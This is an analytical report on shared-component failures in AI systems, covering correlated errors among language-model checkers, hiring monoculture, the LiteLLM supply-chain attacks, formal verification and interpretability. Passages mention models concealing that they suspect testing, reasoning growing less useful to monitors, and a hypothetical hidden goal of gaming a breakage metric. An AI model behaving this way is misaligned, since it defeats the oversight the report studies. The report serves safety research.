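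Even a small beta, the share of failures that come from a common cause, can make a backup much more likely to fail along with the main system. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, both miss the same plan 1 time in 10,000. If beta is 10%, the probability that both miss it is 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 11 in 10,000.

If one failure is enough for a disaster, however, the first row matters most and sharing components looks much safer. A hundred independently designed AIs that could each escape human control would create a hundred separate chances of an escape. The last row matters more when systems can cover for each other, as warehouses can when only one stops.

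Engineers must also decide which components to group together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for similarities in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, but warns that uncertainties in the analysis can inflate the estimated risk. Two loaders that use the same library to print labels may share no important weakness.

### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even if nothing breaks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the applicants or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

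To simplify their model, suppose one applicant is outstanding and a hundred others are ordinary. A firm's own ranking puts the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When a ranking fails, it puts that person so far down that no firm using it will hire them. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
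|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 42% if both had kept their own rankings. The chance that either firm hires the applicant falls from 84% to 80%, because the second firm now repeats the first firm's mistake instead of correcting it.

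Kleinberg and Raghavan prove only that this can happen for a wide class of rankings. In this example, a shared algorithm would beat two private rankings if it were right more than 84% of the time. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own ranking, which finds the outstanding applicant 92% of the time. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

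Overall welfare can hide what happens to particular people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied records from pymetrics, a company that screened about 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks, and pymetrics's models used the results to recommend or reject each applicant.

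On average, the models rejected 42% of applications. If every job had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all ten. Rejection rates vary from job to job, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more people rejected for every job than chance would produce.

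Applicants were rarely assessed by the same model at two companies, so shared models weren't the main cause. But pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so different models used the same data to assess that person.

To test whether these applicants were unsuitable for every job, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people tend to apply for related jobs. When the researchers simulated that, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study didn't test whether the games predict how well someone does a job, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

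Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants who received only rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different jobs and different stages of hiring, but the contrast suggests that relying on a single vendor made a difference.

Using several vendors may not be enough to prevent shared failures. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none.

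The same simulations also showed some advantages of monoculture. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the few applicants it ranked highly had many offers to choose from. Firms also made the best hires when they used the latest models, whose errors were fewer but more alike than those of randomly selected models.

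### Can different models check each other?

A warehouse might have several language models check each loading plan and then go with the majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine models got the same 51 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such question.

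Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The "right" answers came from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But allowing for how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

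Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent alone.

Voting can discard a right answer that one of the models found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

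Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Voting among the models could not have solved these problems, because none of them had the right answer. Seventeen is a small number of cases, though, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

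Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a more different checker may help so little. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r. The chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both are wrong in 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of cases. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. In tests, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared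 errors more than choosing a more different one.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If parcels A and B are known to differ in weight, an engineer could ask both checkers whether A is heavier than B and, separately, whether A is lighter. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. If both answer yes only to the question whose correct answer is no, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

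Differences are more useful in some kinds of work. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write the same program independently and found that the programs still shared many failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and found that combining several versions improved reliability on average. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a result by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three agent-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But the same paper warns that buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because the companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base models.

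### Two attacks on one library

Shared software can also fail because somebody attacks it. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to AI services from many companies. A warehouse could use it to switch its loader from one company's model to another's. Twice in 2026, attackers released versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys.

In March, the attackers got into LiteLLM by first compromising another shared component, the security scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system installed automatically (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). Users then downloaded the compromised versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python packages. PyPI received the first warning after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked the versions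 after 2 hours 32 minutes. It estimates that 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

Estimates of the exposure vary. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) describes an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The analysis also found that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them had no version limit that would have kept out the bad release. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines, but said these figures were a reconstruction that others needed to verify.

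Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was one of the victims. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Unconfirmed reports said the attackers might have obtained information about its customers' secret projects. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that the breach led to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. The effects of a flaw in a scanner had therefore spread to a library, then to a supplier, and possibly to several competing AI companies.

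*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May. LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing a key to their platform for running AI agents. They removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. The agents needed only to propose changes to code, but the platform held a login with full control over all of LiteLLM's code. An attacker who found the key could therefore take over the whole project.

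A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The developers had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish bug fixes faster. Wang notes that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway.

The bad version came out at 11:40 UTC on October 21. The developers noticed it shortly before 13:00, PyPI's copies were unavailable by 13:23, and the last copies elsewhere were gone by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen logins at the victims' expense. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

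Removing the bad version within hours prevented many more installations, but it couldn't protect passwords that had already been stolen. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the October version on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key that the computer could reach. Attackers prefer popular targets, so sharing a part can make its failure more likely as well as more widespread. The table at the start of this section doesn't account for this, because it assumes that sharing a part leaves its chance of failure at 1%.

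Other shared parts would take longer to repair than a library. Fixing a flaw in the Model Context Protocol itself, rather than in one program that uses it, would require a revised standard, and then the makers of many harnesses and tools would have to update their software. Repairing a trained model may require more training, and downloaded copies may never get the repair.

### One repair for everyone

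A repair to a shared component can also reach everyone who uses it. In a two-week project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious, and supplied tests that let Mozilla's engineers confirm and fix them quickly. If 100 companies had each written their own browser, someone would have had to search each one for vulnerabilities.

Goertzel's *DeAI After Mythos* cites this project in an April 2026 discussion of cheap AI bug-finding. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and had given only a small group of partners access to it. Goertzel argues that many old flaws did no harm only because finding them took rare skill and patience. AI, which attackers can use as well as defenders, is removing that protection.

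He applies this to ASI:Chain, a network for running and coordinating AI agents that his organisation is building partly from Hyperon components. He says it is no longer enough to call such a system "provably secure by design", because a proof covers only particular properties of particular code under stated assumptions. He wants the project to state publicly exactly which small core its users must trust. He also wants the proofs to cover permissions, including how one agent passes its access to another and how someone can revoke that access.

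Goertzel expects attackers to concentrate on everything around the core, such as key management, software updates and connections to other programs, so he wants continuous testing and monitoring as well as proofs. The attack on LiteLLM six months later, in October, fits this prediction well. The attacker used a leaked key and the release system, so a proof that LiteLLM's own code was correct wouldn't have helped.

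Goertzel gives OmegaClaw a different job, which is to assess reports from AI bug-finders. These tools may produce far more reports than people can review, and some will be wrong. OmegaClaw would check whether someone can reproduce each flaw, whether it exists in the version people are running, and whether an attacker could reach it. It would then use Hyperon's logic to update its confidence as evidence came in. This is a sensible use for a system that tracks uncertainty, but Goertzel reports no test of how well it works and says OmegaClaw would first need access to many new kinds of evidence. Using OmegaClaw to judge flaws in ASI:Chain would also create a common-cause problem, because a fault in a Hyperon component that both used could affect the system and its checker together.

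More scrutiny of a shared component helps only if it covers the ways people use that component. US guidelines call for a closer look when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Averaged over all jobs, the vendor pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that about 11% of positions fell below the 80% line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, which a test of the vendor's overall results would have missed.

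### When sharing reduces the risk

Suppose separate loaders each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious fault, and better testing lowers this to 0.1% for a shared loader. The average number of failures falls from one a year to one every ten years, but all 100 loaders now fail together. Let m be how many times worse it is for them to fail together than one at a time. Sharing reduces the expected harm if

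0.1% × m < 1%, which means m < 10.

For warehouses that ship books, m might be 2, because customers can wait a few days. For warehouses that supply hospitals, it could be well over 10, because hospitals could not borrow medicine from each other. If nobody could recover from the harm, even an excellent safety record might not be enough.

This comparison assumes that separate loaders fail independently, but the studies of language models suggest that they often wouldn't. If half of the separate loaders' failures had a common cause, all 100 would have a 0.5% chance of failing together each year, five times the chance with the well-tested shared loader. Insisting on separate systems is therefore worthwhile only if they fail differently.

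Operators can also reduce m by keeping a fallback that doesn't use the shared part. A second language model may be a poor fallback, for the reasons given by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues. A pressure sensor that stops the arm when a box starts to collapse would be better, and so would staff who can still load a van by hand.

The speed of updates also matters, but faster isn't always better. PyPI recommends that programmers set their software to ignore new releases for a period such as three days, with an exception for security fixes. This delay would have kept out the bad versions of LiteLLM in both attacks, since all of them were gone within three hours. But a delay works only if someone examines new releases in the meantime. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malicious code, but PyPI also received 13 reports from worried users in March, and it might have received fewer if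 everyone had waited.

A platform can get some of both benefits by updating in stages. If 5 of the 100 warehouses install a new loader first, a fault that appears within days affects 5 sites instead of 100. But the trial won't reveal a fault that appears only when a new kind of packaging arrives everywhere months later, or a misaligned model that behaves well until most of the warehouses depend on it.

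## Is a system built from explicit parts easier to inspect and correct?

When a parcel loader crushes a lamp, an engineer has to find out why and stop it from happening again. Supporters of unified architectures argue that this is much easier if the loader is built from explicit parts, such as written rules, recorded beliefs or services with fixed jobs, than if one trained network makes every decision. They could be right even if explicit parts don't make the loader more capable.

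### Readable beliefs and sound rules

In Hyperon, the engineer could look up the belief that the lamp was sturdy, along with the evidence for it. If the belief came from a mistaken report, the engineer could delete that report and have the logic recalculate. In the earlier example of green wrapping, removing the second warehouse's report would raise the share of evidence for "fragile" from 0.34 back to 0.9. A neural network has no list of beliefs to edit in this way, because it uses the same weights to assess lamps, vases and books.

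Hyperon's goals are harder to look up. Goertzel and colleagues want it to have both explicitly represented goals and goals that emerge from how its parts organise themselves. Goertzel describes some of these emergent goals dissolving while others form. An engineer could therefore read every stored goal and still miss one that the loader was pursuing.

Domingos's version of the claim depends on soundness. A reasoning method is sound if every answer it gives follows from the program's facts and rules. When a program that uses a sound method reaches a false conclusion, the engineer can rule out the reasoning and look for a false fact or a bad rule. Domingos also points out that a logical rule is both a statement about the world and a procedure for working something out, so the engineer can read the same rule that the computer runs.

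Soundness doesn't help with missing facts. In tensor logic, every entry in a table is 0 unless something makes it 1. If nobody has recorded whether the lamp is fragile, its entry in the Fragile table is 0, the table of violations stays empty, and a checker that looks only for violations approves the plan. In the same situation, MeTTa would return an unfinished expression, which at least shows the engineer which fact is missing.

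Neither design has been properly tested for these advantages. OmegaClaw's record can show how the agent combined its evidence, but not why its language model wrote a particular belief. The published experiments on tensor logic measured whether its answers were correct, but not whether people could find the causes of its errors.

### Bounded services and steps people can follow

In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler described Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which divides work among many services instead of giving it to one agent. Each service takes a defined request, works on it with limited time and resources, and returns a result. One service might design a loading plan, another might predict which items would get crushed, and a third might look for other faults. Even AI development would be a set of services under human direction.

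People would mostly inspect what passes between services. They can read the plan that the designer sends to the critic, and they can replace the critic without changing the designer. A service that stops after delivering a plan also has little chance to pursue a goal of its own for months. But each service can still be a large neural network that nobody understands.

CAIS was partly a forecast, and some of it has come true. Businesses now connect many specialised tools and agents. However, a large share of these run on a few general models, and some agents, such as OmegaClaw, keep memories and continue working without a new request. This weakens the limits on time and scope that made Drexler's services easy to control.

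Conjecture, a London company, proposed Cognitive Emulation in 2023. It wanted to build systems that reason as people do, using only steps that a person could follow, without copying the brain's biology. Such a system would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses, so its builders could predict what it could and couldn't do. They would minimize computation that nobody understands, which Conjecture called "magic".

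Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it didn't want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. It doesn't appear to have published a test of a complete system since then, so outsiders can judge the aim but not the method.

Today's leading language models also write out their reasoning, which makes them look a little like cognitive emulations, but nothing guarantees that the written steps produced the answer. A model could decide from a photograph that the lamp is sturdy and then write a paragraph about the thickness of its box. Mainstream AI is also moving away from what Conjecture wanted, because models are getting better at working without written steps. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6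 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A world model with a proof checker

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a design in which the AI itself can be as opaque as any neural network. People instead inspect three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically what each action would do; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in that world model.

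Suppose the loader's arm has to put a vase in the van. The world model has four states, and the AI gives each one a score:

| State of the vase | What happens next | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly gripped | 98% placed, 2% slipping | 0.003 |
| Slipping | 90% firmly gripped, 10% dropped | 0.11 |
| Placed | Nothing more | 0 |
| Dropped | Nothing more | 1 |

The verifier checks that the average score after the next step is never higher than the current score:

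- firmly gripped: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022, which is below 0.003
- slipping: 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1027, which is below 0.11

The score never rises on average, never falls below 0, and reaches 1 if the vase drops, so the chance of a drop can't be greater than the starting score. For a firmly gripped vase, that chance is at most 0.3%.

Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* includes a version of it among the certificates that AI could supply for systems too complicated for a person to analyse. A real arm has infinitely many positions, so a neural network might have to learn the scores. Good scores can be very hard to find, but a small, trusted program can check them with much less computation, so the engineer doesn't need to know how the AI found them.

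The proof's guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose damp boxes slip 20% of the time instead of the 2% the model assumes. The true chance of a drop is then 2.4%, eight times the limit in the proof, although the proof contains no mistake. Ammann's programme therefore also plans to monitor whether events fit the model. In 50 lifts, the model predicts about one slip from a firm grip. If the monitor counted ten, it could switch to a simpler backup controller.

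The specification can also be incomplete. An empty van satisfies "Nothing rests on a fragile parcel", so a loader that leaves everything on the dock provably satisfies it too. Adding "and every parcel is in the van" fixes that, but still allows the arm to block a fire exit. Ammann notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

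These problems are easier to manage in software because engineers can describe exactly what a program does. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Cost was the main obstacle to formal verification, but it is falling fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

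The guarantees are narrow. Anthropic says that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or programs that run without crashing but give the wrong answer. Within those limits, though, the proof covers every case, not just the ones someone thinks to test.

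This work also weakens the link between explicit parts and unified architectures. Claude, a trained network, wrote readable code with a proof without anyone having to make its own reasoning readable. A company that wants explicit, checkable software can therefore have an opaque model write it.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme to put the idea of guaranteed safety into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and should end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build agreement to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies that the AI's plan is safe before letting it act.

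The programme has dropped or changed much of that plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the search for a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

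ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. The first-round projects continued, including one on medicine supply chains. ARIA says rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally powerful AI without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

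ARIA abandoned an assumption about who would have access to powerful AI, but it didn't abandon the mathematics. The programme hasn't shown that its methods can guarantee the safety of a system as complicated as a national grid. The most developed idea in Dalrymple's interview was much smaller, a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

The planned tools would still be useful to people who build explicit systems. Ammann wants a database that can reject a change unless it includes a valid proof. If Hyperon's stacking rule were stored there, a faulty process might fail to delete it, because nobody could prove that the loader was still safe without it. When two changes conflicted, the database would also show which requirement they broke, not just which lines of text differed.

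One open question Ammann lists is how much help people can get from AI they don't fully trust. A proof checker catches a false proof, whoever wrote it, but it can't catch a specification that an AI has made too weak. Ammann's team is therefore also working on tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Does the symbol mean what its name says?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI programs that contained symbols such as HAPPINESS with nothing behind them except an English word. He suggested replacing the words with meaningless labels to see whether the program still looked impressive. Yudkowsky later made this renaming test widely known in AI safety. Here are the three lines of MeTTa from the Hyperon section after renaming:

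```
(= (G1 $x) (and (G2 $x) (G3 $x)))
(= (G2 G4) True)
(= (G3 G4) True)
```

The program works exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell that G1 means "can bear weight", G2 "rigid", G3 "has a flat top" and G4 "books". The same lines could mean that a person can vote if they are an adult and a citizen, and that Ann is both. The original names gave information about parcels to the reader but not to the program.

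The test doesn't show that symbols are useless. If G2 is connected to a pressure sensor, an engineer can press different boxes against the sensor and discover that G2 has something to do with rigidity. G2's meaning then comes from that connection, so renaming it wouldn't change what it means.

The loader relies on an image network to identify which parcels are "fragile". Suppose most of the fragile parcels in the training photographs came from one shop, and the network learned to recognise the shop's logo. The rule would still be "nothing may rest on a fragile parcel", but the loader would protect everything from that shop and crush vases from anywhere else. An engineer who checked only the rule would find nothing wrong. Finding the fault takes an experiment, such as showing the network vases in plain boxes and books in boxes with the logo.

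Some symbols don't start with a name. Domingos describes programs that learn rules from examples and invent relations that don't appear in the data, and he compares these relations to the hidden variables in a neural network. Someone then has to work out what each relation means. A language model in a hybrid system could choose the names, but a plausible name might be wrong.

Long before Goertzel wrote about goals that grow back, Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for knowledge: whether it would grow back if it were deleted. He saw this as a sign of real understanding, because it means the knowledge is connected to many other things the system knows. But mistakes can grow back too. If the loader concluded from 40 old delivery records that lamps are sturdy, it could reach the same conclusion again the day after someone deleted it, so the engineer would also have to find and correct the records.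 An isolated fact is easier to remove, but a system made of isolated facts wouldn't be very intelligent.

### Faults that no single part contains

An engineer can understand every part of a system and still not know what the parts will do together. TacAir-Soar has 8,000 rules, which form about 32 million pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them all for conflicts would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 267 years, and some faults arise only when three or more rules interact.

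A PRIMUS loader could develop a fault of this kind through its attention system, which spreads importance along links. Parcels from new customers have few links, so the loader's logic would rarely process the evidence about them. If the loader treated parcels as sturdy until it had evidence that they were fragile, it would crush more parcels from new customers than from old ones. The loader has no rule for handling new customers' parcels carelessly, so reading its rules wouldn't reveal the problem, but comparing breakages by customer would.

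When something goes wrong, explicit systems have an advantage because they can record which facts and rules led to a decision. An engineer might then need to read 12 rules instead of 8,000. The record is less helpful if the cause was something the system didn't take into account, such as missing evidence about a new customer.

The proof record also doesn't show how a language model arrived at any false premises it gave the logic, and if the model skipped the logic, as the one in OmegaClaw can, there is no proof to read. In either case, the engineer has to look inside the network to find out why the model did this.

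### What researchers can see inside trained networks

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic's team long aimed to break a network into understandable components and describe completely how these produce its behaviour. Lindsey says this has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

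After years of work, two of the best-equipped teams in the field have stopped making a full explanation of a trained network their main goal, which partly supports the case for explicit systems. But engineers don't need a full explanation to find a particular fault, and tools for partial explanations have improved.

One such tool turns a network's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy learns to put a list of numbers from inside the model into words, and the second learns to recover the numbers from those words. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. For the parcel loader, the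 description might read "plain box, probably a lamp, sender often packs badly".

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other techniques. They also tested whether AI agents could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

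The descriptions can still be wrong, because the training doesn't directly reward accurate or readable ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

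Another tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts a model is using partway through its processing. If someone asks which continent Tokyo is in, the concept "Japan" might appear before the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's activity into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings. It identified the intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, though they present the work as preliminary.

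Trained networks have their own version of the renaming problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. An engineer could start by running the same tool on a random network. If the explanations of the random network were just as convincing, the original ones would not be evidence about the loader.

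Models may also be getting harder to monitor even as the tools improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### The comparison nobody has made

The most useful evidence would be an experiment in which people or programs looked for the same kinds of faults in an explicit system and a trained network, then tried to repair them, but no such experiment seems to exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only language models. Claude's proofs exposed bugs in ordinary software, which isn't an AI system with beliefs and goals. The conversation with Max Botnick, the OmegaClaw agent, comes closer to such a test. Max had recorded its inflated beliefs in plain words and still missed the errors, so making beliefs readable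 doesn't ensure that errors are caught. But that was one conversation, with no comparison.

A proper test could use three parcel loaders. One would have written rules and an image network, one would be a language model with an ordinary harness, and one would be a language model that could also use explicit logic. Their builders would first adjust them until they broke about the same number of parcels. A separate team would then put one fault into each of many copies and leave some copies alone, to catch investigators who see faults everywhere. The faults could include:

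- a false fact, such as "lamps are sturdy"
- a rule that lacks a necessary condition
- an image network that responds to a logo instead of the contents
- two reasonable rules or instructions that cause harm together
- a hidden goal, such as leaving fragile parcels on the dock to keep the breakage rate low

The team should match the faults by how many parcels they damage, so that it doesn't compare an obvious mistake in one loader with a subtle one in another. Human engineers and AI agents would then get the same time and budget to investigate each loader, and the best tools available for it. The team would record whether they found the fault, whether their repair worked on new parcels a month later, and whether it caused new mistakes.

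Extra versions of the experiment could measure how much the names and explanations help. Some investigators would get the rule-based loader with its normal names, others with meaningless labels, and others with a few misleading names. Those studying the language models would sometimes get descriptions from a random network. If misleading names hurt investigators more than normal names helped them, readability would be a risk as well as a benefit.

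If the true rate at which investigators find faults were 70% in one loader and 50% in another, the test would need about 90 investigations of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing five kinds of fault separately would take about five times as many.

Explicit rules will probably make false facts and missing conditions easier to find, since an engineer can trace a bad decision back to the rules behind it. They should help much less with the logo and the conflicting rules. The loader that combines a language model with logic is the hardest to predict and the most relevant to systems like OmegaClaw. If investigators found no more faults in it than in the ordinary language model, adding logic would have done little to make inspection easier. They might also find more faults without repairing more, if the language model kept writing the same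 false beliefs back into memory.
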